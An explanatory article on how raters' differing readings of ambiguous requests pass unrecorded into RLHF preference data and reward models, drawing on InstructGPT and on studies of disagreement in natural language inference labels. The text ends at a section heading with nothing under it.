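# How rater disagreement about the meaning of a request enters AI training

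## How a rater's reading of a request becomes training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Training a model to predict text is not enough to make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how Llama 3.1, a large model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" when it has only had this training. It gives George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Developers train the model further so that it answers and stops, and much of that training uses human judgement. They pay people, known as raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), to write good responses and to choose the better of two responses. The best-known method of training on human judgement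 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Before judging a response, a rater has to decide what the user was asking for. Raters usually don't notice this step because they all interpret the request the same way. Sometimes they interpret it differently, and then two careful raters can give opposite verdicts on a response that both would call accurate and well written. The training data include both verdicts but usually not how each rater interpreted the request.

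### Requests and readings

A request is anything a user writes to an assistant, such as a question or an instruction. A reading is one way of understanding what a sentence or request means or asks for. A request is ambiguous when a word or phrase in it has two or more distinct meanings. For example, "transformer" in "What is a transformer?" can mean a piece of electrical equipment or a type of neural network. A request is underspecified when the user leaves out something a reader would need to decide which response is best, such as which league is meant in "What is the best team in the league?"

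Both examples come from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks for AI agents, does too. It defines an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations, and an underspecified request as one that lacks information the agent needs to do the task. Other papers use "underspecified" more broadly. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) applies it to any question whose interpretation a reader cannot settle without more context. This includes a question about when "the Giants" last went to the playoffs, because the name could mean a football team or a baseball team.

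In a hypothetical case, a user writes "When does the football season start?" and a company shows the request to 100 raters. Sixty think it is about American football and 40 think it is about association football (soccer). The word "football" is ambiguous, and the request is also underspecified, because even a reader who is sure of the sport must guess the country, league and year. Response A is about the American football season and response B is about the association football season. Both are correct and equally well written. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about football as though the word had only one meaning.

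### From demonstration to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the stages OpenAI used as the standard pipeline, but cautions that production teams usually repeat them.

A writer receives a request and composes the response the assistant should give. Developers then train the model to imitate such demonstrations (InstructGPT's came from about 13,000 requests). If a request asks for a date in football, a writer who thinks of American football will give one for the NFL, the American professional league. The company stores the request and the response. A reader can infer from the pair which sport the writer had in mind, but nothing shows that the writer chose between meanings, so the pair has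 the same form as one whose request had only one possible meaning. According to Lambert, language models now write most of these responses, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The interpretation then comes from a model, but it is still not recorded.

OpenAI's raters next compared responses, ranking between four and nine for each request. A ranking of K responses contains K(K - 1)/2 preference pairs, each a judgement of which of two responses to the same request is better, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The instructions told raters to do their best to infer what the user intended and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Permission to skip probably helps less than it seems to, because a rater who has only ever known "football" to mean one sport has no reason to find a question about it unclear. Ouyang and colleagues also note that the raters had not written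 the requests themselves and could be wrong about what a user meant.

The rating form came close to recording how a rater read the request, but it had no question about which task the rater took to be the correct one. Raters gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction or task. In the football case, 60 raters would answer yes to that question for B and 40 would answer yes for A. The project marked some requests as ambiguous, but Ouyang and colleagues list no field for the sense a rater then used.

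A company can also decide in advance how raters should read a request. In its instructions for the final evaluation of the models, not for collecting training data, OpenAI asked raters to be sensitive to international differences and gave the example that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Under such a rule, the 60 would have to vote against their own reading, and the votes would reflect the company's.

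Once raters have voted, someone has to combine their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions every team must make, including whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Zhang and colleagues note that when several people judged the same pair, earlier projects kept only the majority's choice. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost, so the votes were combined later, when one reward model was fitted to all of them. Anthropic's early raters also marked how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that the training used only which response they preferred.

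The reward model is itself a language model, which developers alter so that it outputs one number, a score, for a request and a response taken together. They usually fit it to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B, r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r_A rises above r_B. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula comes from a simpler one in which each item has a positive strength p, and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives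 the version above.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising the average of -log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the pairs. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, each votes for the response that suits their own reading, and 60 choose A. The best fit gives A a 0.6 probability of being preferred, which requires a gap r_A - r_B of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Taking a majority vote first would remove the 40 dissenting votes and widen the gap. The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 raters had thought of the same sport and 60 of them had preferred A's phrasing.

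*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects raters' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is the rater's identity, which the reward model doesn't receive because developers pool the votes anonymously. A rater's reading of the request also fits the definition. In the paper's notation, the value of a response is u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. In the football case, z is the sport. Response A has the higher value for one sport and response B for the other, but the reward model has to score both without z as an input.

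No rater takes part in the last step. The assistant generates responses to a further set of requests (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the model trained on the demonstrations. Because A scores 0.41 above B, training favors A. If this effect is strong enough, American football becomes the assistant's default reading, which it acts on when a request doesn't make clear which sport the user means.

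### What agreement figures measure

Teams that collect several judgements per item usually report how far the raters agree. The plainest figure is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data, and called it quite high, since researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raw agreement flatters the data, though, because people who answer at random also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

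kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If OpenAI's raters had chosen between two options and picked each half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and their 72.6% agreement rate would give a kappa of about 0.45. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but is calculated from disagreements, and it can be used with any number of raters, missing answers and graded scales.

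Kappa and alpha usually describe a whole dataset. For a single item researchers can compute the entropy of the label distribution, that is, of the shares of raters who chose each label. They multiply each share by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. Unanimity gives 0 bits and an even two-way split gives 1 bit. The football question gives

-(0.6 × log2 0.6 + 0.4 × log2 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits,

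which is nearly the maximum. Entropy is useful wherever many people label the same item, as in some studies of natural language inference (judging whether a second sentence is true, false or undecided given a first). It measures how evenly people split and leaves the cause open. Two meanings can produce 0.97 bits, and so can a difference of taste or a batch of careless clicking.

### Meaning, taste and values

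Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem describes, in couplets, the fish dreaming as it circles its bowl, and the other plays on the fish's three-second memory. Raters might well split 60 to 40 over these poems too, but unlike the raters of the football question, they would all have understood the request in the same way and would differ in taste.

The two cases differ in whether adding the missing words to the request would end the disagreement. If the user asks when the NFL season starts, the 40 raters who wanted B switch to A, and all that has changed is their understanding of the question. The raters who disagree about the goldfish poem would still disagree unless the user stated a preference for one style. Disagreement over moral or political values is like the poem case, because people can understand a question the same way and still want different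 answers.

When Malaviya and colleagues gave human raters made-up follow-up questions and answers that filled in the user's situation, agreement among the raters rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The added context covered preferences about length and format as well as meaning, so this modest gain does not show how much disagreement was due to unclear wording. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) names semantic ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as distinct sources of disagreement, and describes the usual practice as fitting one reward model to the pooled judgements.

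Keeping the sources of disagreement apart matters because their remedies differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss the rating criterion "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering advice the user can act on. If raters' values really differ, they argue, personalised models may be appropriate, but if raters interpret the criterion differently, the team should improve the rating task. They add that asking the same person twice will not expose the problem, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. It also would not expose a rater who always takes "football" to mean American football.

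### Three assumptions of the usual practice

Ghafouri and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the standard pipeline: each rater has a preference about the responses, the rating task captures it, and combining the votes of raters who disagree recovers the truth. They consider this a fair approximation for many tasks, especially when one response is clearly better. It depends on raters having stable views and a shared understanding of what they are judging, and on an interface that does not distort their answers.

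Each of the 100 football raters prefers a particular answer and would presumably prefer it again tomorrow. It is less clear that the task captures those preferences. When a rater prefers A if the question is about American football, the task records a vote for A without that condition.

The example fits worst at the step of combining votes. Using a thousand raters instead of 100 would only give a firmer estimate of the 60-40 split, because the disagreement isn't random error around one right answer. If it were, the errors would tend to cancel, and adding raters would make the majority more reliable. The split describes the people the company recruited, and it is evidence of what this user meant only to the extent that users resemble them.

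## What repeated judgements of the same sentence show

The 60-40 split over "football" is an invented example, but researchers can test real splits by asking many more people to judge the same sentence. If the disagreement is random error, the ratings should gather around one answer, but if people understand the sentence in different ways, a new group of raters should split much as the first group did.

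The largest tests of this kind use natural language inference, in which raters judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is true, false or undecided given another (the premise). If the premise is that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, it is true that she is outside (entailment), false that she is in her living room (contradiction), and undecided whether she has brown hair (neutral). Raters don't choose which of two texts is nicer to read, so most differences of taste don't affect the results. But raters may disagree about how sure they must be before they call something true, and the sentences are not requests to an assistant.

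### Fifty ratings of each pair

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets. They limited sentences to 20 words and balanced the sample across the possible answers. Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, come up repeatedly in this research. SNLI's premises are image captions, and MNLI's come from sources such as letters, fiction and telephone conversations.

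Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated each pair by moving a slider. The left end meant that the hypothesis was definitely false, the right end that it was definitely true, and the middle that it could be either. The software stored each position as a number from -50 to 50, which the raters did not see. The instructions were deliberately short because the aim was to learn what people infer when nobody tells them which inferences count.

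Careless raters could produce disagreement on their own, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked for them first. They compared each person's scores with those of everyone else who had rated the same pairs, and dropped 14 of the 509 people because their scores were far out of line. They dropped another 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They also removed a few pairs with too little data, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If anything, this cleaning makes the raters look more alike than they are, since someone with honest but unusual readings can look like someone who isn't paying attention.

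People also use sliders differently. One rater may seldom leave the middle third while another goes straight to the ends. To correct for this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the ratings to z-scores:

z = (rating - rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean, and both figures come from one rater's scores in one batch of 20 pairs. For a rater whose scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 20, a rating of 40 becomes (40 - 10)/20 = 1.5. Each rater's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes two people's scores for the same pair comparable. Scores from different batches are still not comparable, but the analysis did not need to compare them.

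### One bell curve or several

If a pair has one true answer and raters miss it by random amounts, their scores should roughly follow a single bell curve centred on that answer. A harder pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. A second peak appears only if many raters differ from the first answer in the same direction and by about the same amount, which is unlikely if their errors are random. Careless clicks land all along the slider, so they mostly thicken the tails.

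Pavlick and Kwiatkowski turned this reasoning into a test. For each pair they set aside ten ratings at random. To the rest, 29 on average, they fitted a single bell curve and also a mixture, which adds several bell curves together:

p(x) = w_1 N(x; m_1, s_1) + ... + w_k N(x; m_k, s_k)

Here p(x) is the probability density at score x, and N(x; m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The weights w add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of raters who belong to that curve. The fitting procedure set the number of curves, k, which could be one. To measure how probable each model made the ten ratings they had set aside, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski added up log p(x) over those ratings. They did this for ten random divisions of the ratings and averaged the results.

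Testing on the ratings set aside makes the comparison fair. A mixture is more flexible than a single curve, so it can nearly always match the ratings used to fit it at least as well. But if its extra peak is an accident of those 29 people, it will tend to do worse than the single curve on the other ten.

Suppose half the raters cluster around -1 and half around 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-fitting single normal curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. For a new rating of 1, this curve gives a density of 0.24, while a mixture of two normal curves, one for each group, gives 0.66. The single curve is highest at 0, a rating that hardly anyone would give, where its density is 0.38 and the mixture's is 0.005.

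For most of the 496 pairs, the two models did equally well, so one peak was enough. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the remaining ratings better. About 20% of the pairs had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and very few needed a third. In one of the pairs with two peaks, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

The sample had only short sentences and a deliberate balance of answers, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary text. It may also include some pairs whose scores have only one peak, because two curves with nearby centres can add up to a single lopsided hump, and scores that bunch at one end of a slider are lopsided too. A second peak is hard to explain by random noise, but it could come from a mistake that many people share, such as overlooking a "not".

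### Two peaks in later rating studies

Averaging ratings is most misleading when they cluster around two different values. Grove and White illustrate this in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge* with the sentence "My uncle is running the race" and the question of how likely it is, from 1 to 10, that the uncle has good managerial skills. People who picture him as a runner might answer about 2 and people who picture him organising the event might answer about 8, so the average of 5 describes neither group.

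Grove and White looked for the same thing in real ratings of verbs such as "discover". Raters judged, for example, whether Helen is certain that Danny ate the last cupcake when she asks, "Did Amanda discover that Danny ate the last cupcake?" Average answers for twenty such verbs rise smoothly from "pretend" to "be annoyed". But the individual ratings fitted better with models in which each use of a verb either implies certainty or doesn't than with models in which verbs imply it to different degrees. This held for an earlier team's data, a replication and two new datasets. A smooth scale of averages can therefore come from people choosing between two readings.

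Other sentences seem to produce only one peak. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 25 to 30 slider ratings for each of 210 everyday inferences, such as the step from "A drought occurred in the region" to "The crops perished". Raters disagreed, most of all on inferences of middling likelihood, but a standard statistical test found no significant evidence of more than one peak for any inference. Kamath and colleagues contrast this with the 2019 result and suggest that, with the right sentences, raters may not divide sharply.

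The sentences may well be the reason, since a sentence about a drought killing crops leaves little to interpret. But the method also changed. These raters practised on five examples with feedback and saw a guide to the slider, which probably brought them closer to one understanding of the task. With at most 30 ratings, the test could also miss a small second group. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, warn that such tests become unstable when an item has only about five raters, as in many datasets.

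Disagreement with one peak was just as repeatable. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. With another 30 people and slightly different wording in the question, the correlation was 0.97. Kamath and colleagues also found no significant difference in how the answers were spread. A rating near the middle of the slider doesn't necessarily indicate doubt. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), which covers nine AI benchmarks, participants often reported high confidence in their middling answers.

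### Adding context

Part of the disagreement could come from how little context the raters had. Someone who reads only one sentence has to imagine the circumstances, and different people will imagine different ones. If this were the main cause, raters should agree more when given more context.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested how context affects disagreement, using sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the sentence with a related word, such as its opposite or a broader term. Some raters compared only the two words, others compared the two sentences, and others read the whole paragraph before judging the hypothesis. Raters disagreed more when they saw more text. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

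In one example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a large group judged the hypothesis false and a smaller group remained undecided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share conventional interpretations of bare words and rely on them when they have no other context. A paragraph gives readers more to reason from, including what the writer seems to mean, and people have fewer shared conventions for interpreting that.

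Reading effort could also explain the higher variance for paragraphs, since they take more attention than single words and tired or hurried raters make more random errors, even when everyone understands the text alike. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge this and point to their other measure, how much better the mixture predicts ratings set aside than the single curve does, because random errors should not produce extra peaks. That advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs. The increase in variance from words to sentences therefore looks like a real division between readers, while the increase from sentences to paragraphs could be mostly due to effort. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, of six text features, only length was significantly linked to disagreement among human coders. That result can't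 separate effort from interpretation, because a longer text both takes more reading and offers more to interpret.

A newer experiment, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), used short texts and the same raters throughout. It took 225 SNLI pairs that earlier raters had labelled neutral, where the caption had left something open. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph it described. The average entropy of their judgements went from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, a difference small enough to be chance, although the photograph should have filled in missing details. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. A photograph can settle what the caption left open, but it can also show something new that people interpret differently.

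Context may still help raters agree, because the paragraphs and photographs in these two experiments were not designed to answer the question that divided them. Follow-up answers about a user's situation come closer to doing that, and agreement rose by a few percentage points when Malaviya and colleagues supplied them.

Riedler and colleagues also asked their raters how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged about 5.4 on unanimous items and still about 4.7 on items where the raters split three to two. If people who rate assistants' responses are similarly confident, few of them will feel unsure enough to skip a request that has two readings.

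### A hundred labels per item

A slider is good for finding peaks in the ratings, but most datasets use fixed labels. For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items: 1,514 from SNLI, 1,599 from MNLI and 1,532 from abductive NLI. Abductive NLI is the closest of the three to a preference pair, because a rater reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks which of two sentences better explains how one led to the other.

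Nie and colleagues were measuring disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement between raters, a common sign of good data, as a check. Instead, they collected easy items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed, and tested their raters on those. For SNLI and MNLI, about 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five such items. Those who passed went through 10 to 12 practice items with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was easy, and the system blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the easy items or got four in a row wrong. Practice and checking removed 14% of the raters, and the average accuracy of those who continued levelled off at around 92%. A few dissenting votes out of 100 may therefore be mistakes, but mistakes are very unlikely to explain an even split.

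One item split evenly, with 50 people choosing entailment and 50 choosing neutral. Its premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and its hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute".

To test whether such splits would recur, Nie and colleagues had 100 different people label 200 items from each of the three sets. They compared the two groups using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two label distributions are identical. The distance was 0.04 for abductive NLI, 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. If they had compared the first group with a guess that gave every label an equal share, the distances would have been between 0.30 and 0.38. The new raters divided in nearly the same proportions as the old ones. This is the most direct evidence in either project that the proportions depend on the sentence and the population of raters,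 not on which individuals took part.

The majority label was less stable than the share of raters choosing each label (last column below). In MNLI, the second group of 100 preferred a different label from the first on 14% of the items. This is unavoidable when splits are close, because a change from 51-49 to 49-51 reverses the majority but hardly alters the distribution.

| Items | How Nie and colleagues chose them | New majority differs from the old label | Same changes as a share of the full set | Second group has the same majority |
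|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Three of the five old labels agreed | 24.97% | 3.78% | 94% |
| MNLI | Three of the five old labels agreed | 31.77% | 5.08% | 86% |
| Abductive NLI | Complete development set | 10.64% | 10.64% | 97% |

The rates of about 25% and 32% apply only to items on which the five original labels had split three to two (or three to one to one). Nie and colleagues took only these items, around 15% of each development set, the portion of SNLI or MNLI that researchers use to check models during their work. The rates therefore do not mean that a quarter or a third of the labels in these datasets are wrong. Each development set has about 10,000 items, and the changes come to about 4% and 5% of the full sets. Those figures are minimums because they leave out any changes that relabelling the other items would have produced, but items on which four or five people had agreed should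 change much less often.

The small number of original raters is enough to explain many of the changes. If 60% of people favour one label and 40% another, five raters will produce a majority for the less popular label 32% of the time. With 100 raters this happens about 2% of the time. Some items that looked contested turned out to be nearly settled. Three of the five original raters said it was true that a woman on a bench wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said it was undecided. The new raters were still split on the parachute item.

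The entropy results show the same selection effect. Average entropy was 0.80 in the SNLI subset. Nie and colleagues had earlier collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI items on which all five original labels agreed, and the average for those was 0.31. They expect that the full SNLI and MNLI sets would have a large group of items near zero. Abductive NLI, the one complete set, fits that expectation. Its items cluster at both ends of the entropy scale, so most either had a clear answer or divided people strongly. A strong division need not involve two meanings, however. In a story about a man who becomes rich and is poor again a year later, 48 raters chose extravagant spending as the better explanation and 52 chose poor money management. Either explanation fits the story, and the wording is not obviously ambiguous.

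Patterns within the selected items may not hold outside them. An earlier study by Haram Choi found that ChaosNLI raters disagreed somewhat more about hypotheses with words such as "no", which change the conclusions a sentence supports. (If a dog barked, an animal barked, but if no dog barked, an animal still might have.) Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, repeated the analysis on the full SNLI and MNLI development sets. The effect disappeared, and raters agreed very slightly more about hypotheses with these words. The comparison is rough because most items in the full sets have only five labels, but it's a good reason not to treat ChaosNLI as a sample of ordinary sentences.

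Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the label probabilities from BERT, an early language model, poorly matched the spread of human answers. Nie and colleagues found that language models from 2020 were about 90% accurate on the items raters agreed on most, but close to guessing on the items raters agreed on least.

Few projects can afford 100 labels per item, and most purposes don't require that many. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on smaller samples of the ChaosNLI labels. About ten raters per item gave most of the benefit for matching the share of raters who chose each label, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were labelled by one rater each.

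## Why readers differ, and how a second reading is told from a mistake

If 100 new people split over a sentence in nearly the same proportions as the last 100, something about the sentence or the task must be dividing them. The proportions don't show the cause, which can be a mistake that many people make. Researchers have looked for causes in the wording of the items and, more recently, in the reasons raters give for their labels.

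### Ten sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, gaps in the guidelines, and habits of the raters. They used 450 of the MNLI items for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 labels each, and 60 more on which no three of the five original raters had agreed. One linguist built the categories while working through the first 400 items. A second linguist joined for the other 110, and the two reached an alpha of 0.69, with partial credit when their categories for an item overlapped.

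| Heading | Category | What raters can take differently | Items | At least 80 of 100 raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | What a word means, or how closely two words are related | 124 | 18% |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | Whether to count something the writer only suggests | 24 | 13% |
| Sentence meaning | Presupposition | Whether to count something the writer takes for granted | 12 | 0% |
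| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether a likely conclusion is certain enough | 165 | 13% |
| Sentence meaning | Imperfection | What a typo or fragment was supposed to be | 22 | 23% |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same person, thing or event | 75 | 15% |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | At what time the hypothesis has to be true | 12 | 25% |
| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | What it means to call a question true or false | 15 | 20% |
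| Rater behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Whether a small unsupported addition matters | 51 | 25% |
| Rater behaviour | High overlap | Whether shared words make up for a difference in meaning | 8 | 0% |

The counts cover the items with 100 labels, and an item can appear in more than one row. The last column shows that raters often agree even when an item leaves room for disagreement. One hypothesis repeats its premise about empty hospital beds and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, but 97 of 100 raters called the hypothesis true. Another hypothesis, about hiring windsurfing equipment, adds "all year round", and only 7 of 100 raters called it true.

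Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that words such as "no", "most" and "only" account for just 3 to 4% of the variation between items in disagreement, measured as entropy.

### Four splits and the assumptions behind them

A vague word can divide raters. In one premise, a speaker complains that a venue, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough, and recalls about 40,000 people squeezing in to watch a game. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five original raters called it true and two called it false. They seem to have assumed different standards for "many", since 40,000 may be few for a stadium but is a lot of people to have in one place. Raters may disagree less when the premise and hypothesis use loosely related words. Given that technological advances come in waves, 82 of 100 raters accepted that advances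 in electronics do too, and 17 were undecided, presumably because they did not assume that a general statement about technology holds for every branch of it.

An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it, and can take back without contradiction. "Some students came" usually suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add that all of them did. In one MNLI example, the premise is that some of the most authentic papyrus in Egypt is on sale at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis is that people can buy authentic papyrus only there. Raters who take "some" to mean "some but not all" conclude that other places sell it too, so they judge the hypothesis false. If "some" means "at least some", the village could have all of it, and the right answer is undecided. The five original raters split three to two in favour of false.

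The most common source of disagreement in the sample was a conclusion that is probable but not certain. In one example, a character calls something absurd, and then "Sir James nodded again." When asked whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 of 100 raters said this was true, 35 were undecided and 2 said it was false. The raters differ in how much certainty they require before calling something true. They may all picture the same scene, in which a man who nods probably agrees, so it isn't clear that they read the sentence differently.

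In one example of unclear reference, raters read that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, had something built for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. They then judged the hypothesis that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. Raters who assume that both sentences are about the same holder of the office call this false, because the holder was her father. Raters who allow that both men could have served at different times are undecided. "False" got 31 votes and "undecided" got 45. Another 24 people called the hypothesis true, which neither assumption supports. Jiang and de Marneffe connect these votes with a habit of overlooking small differences between two sentences. An item with two defensible readings can evidently also collect many mistakes.

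Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a share of votes means different things in such cases. The 63% for Sir James may be close to the probability a typical rater would assign to his agreeing. The 31% for Jahangir is roughly the share of people who made a particular assumption, and each of them may have been quite sure of the answer. They argued this from examples and proposed testing it with sliders or written explanations. The slider studies found one peak for some sentences and two for others, which fits the idea that both kinds of split occur.

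The table lists unclear reference as a gap in the guidelines because a natural language inference project could close it by telling raters to assume a single office-holder. That remedy doesn't work for requests, because a user who asks about football already means one sport or the other.

### The same label for different reasons

Linguists inferred the ten categories from the texts and the votes. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) instead had 48 native speakers of English label 122 MNLI items and explain each label in their own words. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations. One of the researchers then assigned categories based on these explanations. These categories agreed poorly with the linguists' earlier ones for the same items (alpha was 0.30), so a specialist cannot reliably tell from looking at a disputed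 item why people disagreed about it.

The explanations also revealed a cause of disagreement that the taxonomy had missed. In 28 of the 122 items, raters differed over which part of a sentence was its main point. For example, one hypothesis was that the commentator George Stephanopoulos had a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some raters considered whether the following was large, and others considered whether his stance was the reason for it.

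Sometimes raters chose the same label for different reasons, which Jiang and colleagues call within-label variation. They found 16 instances, in about 13% of the items. In one item, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One rater called this false because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another called it false because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. These count as identical votes in a tally of labels, but an instruction that the two sentences could be about different seasons would undermine only the first rater's argument.

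The number of votes for a label therefore doesn't show how many raters share a reading, even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose the 100 football raters see a third response, which says only that the season starts in August. That is true of American college football and of many soccer leagues, so all 100 might approve. The company would see perfect agreement and have no sign that its raters had two sports in mind.

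In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the LiveNLI explanations into eight kinds of reasoning and compared four raters who had labelled the same 115 items. On items where all four chose the same label, two raters gave the same kind of reason only 62% of the time. A shared kind of reason predicted a shared label better than the reverse, but raters who gave the same kind of reason still sometimes chose different labels. For example, two raters considered whether an author's hunches were unrealistic, and both wrote, in effect, that the premise didn't settle it. One chose undecided, as the instructions require, and the other chose false. They seem to have understood the text alike but used the labels differently, so the disagreement looks more like a mistake than a second reading.

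### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' explanations for their labels to identify mistakes. It defines an annotation error as a label given for a reason that the same annotator would reject on review.

Four raters, each a master's student in computational linguistics or a co-author of the paper, labelled the same 500 MNLI items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could also answer "I don't know", and the project set those answers aside. This first round produced 1,933 explanations.

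At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations for every item, including their own, with names removed. The raters judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements in all. They didn't have to agree on a single answer, so two conflicting labels could both be kept. A label counted as an error only if none of the raters who had given it still judged that their own explanation made sense.

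One premise, for example, was that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis was that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert local people. All four raters labelled the hypothesis false. One also labelled it true because both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand", a reason unrelated to the Jesuits. In the second round every rater, including the one who wrote it, rejected that explanation.

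| | First round | Upheld by their authors | Upheld by at least two of the other three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, all items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. The paper reports self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). But it defines an error as a label whose explanations were all withdrawn, and only 129 labels (878 minus 749) met that definition, so at most about a quarter of the items can contain an error. The 188 must therefore include every item on which someone withdrew an explanation. Annotators abandoned 6% of the "undecided" labels, compared with 20% of the "true" labels and 25% of the "false" ones.

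More than one label per item remained on average, so careful raters still disagreed after having time to reconsider. The error rates don't apply to ordinary data, because all 500 items came from Nie and colleagues' low-agreement MNLI set, and raters probably make fewer mistakes on easier sentences. Mistakes seem to cause a minority of disagreements about assistants' responses too, since *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate of under 25% for two preference datasets.

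### Can an author be talked out of a valid reading?

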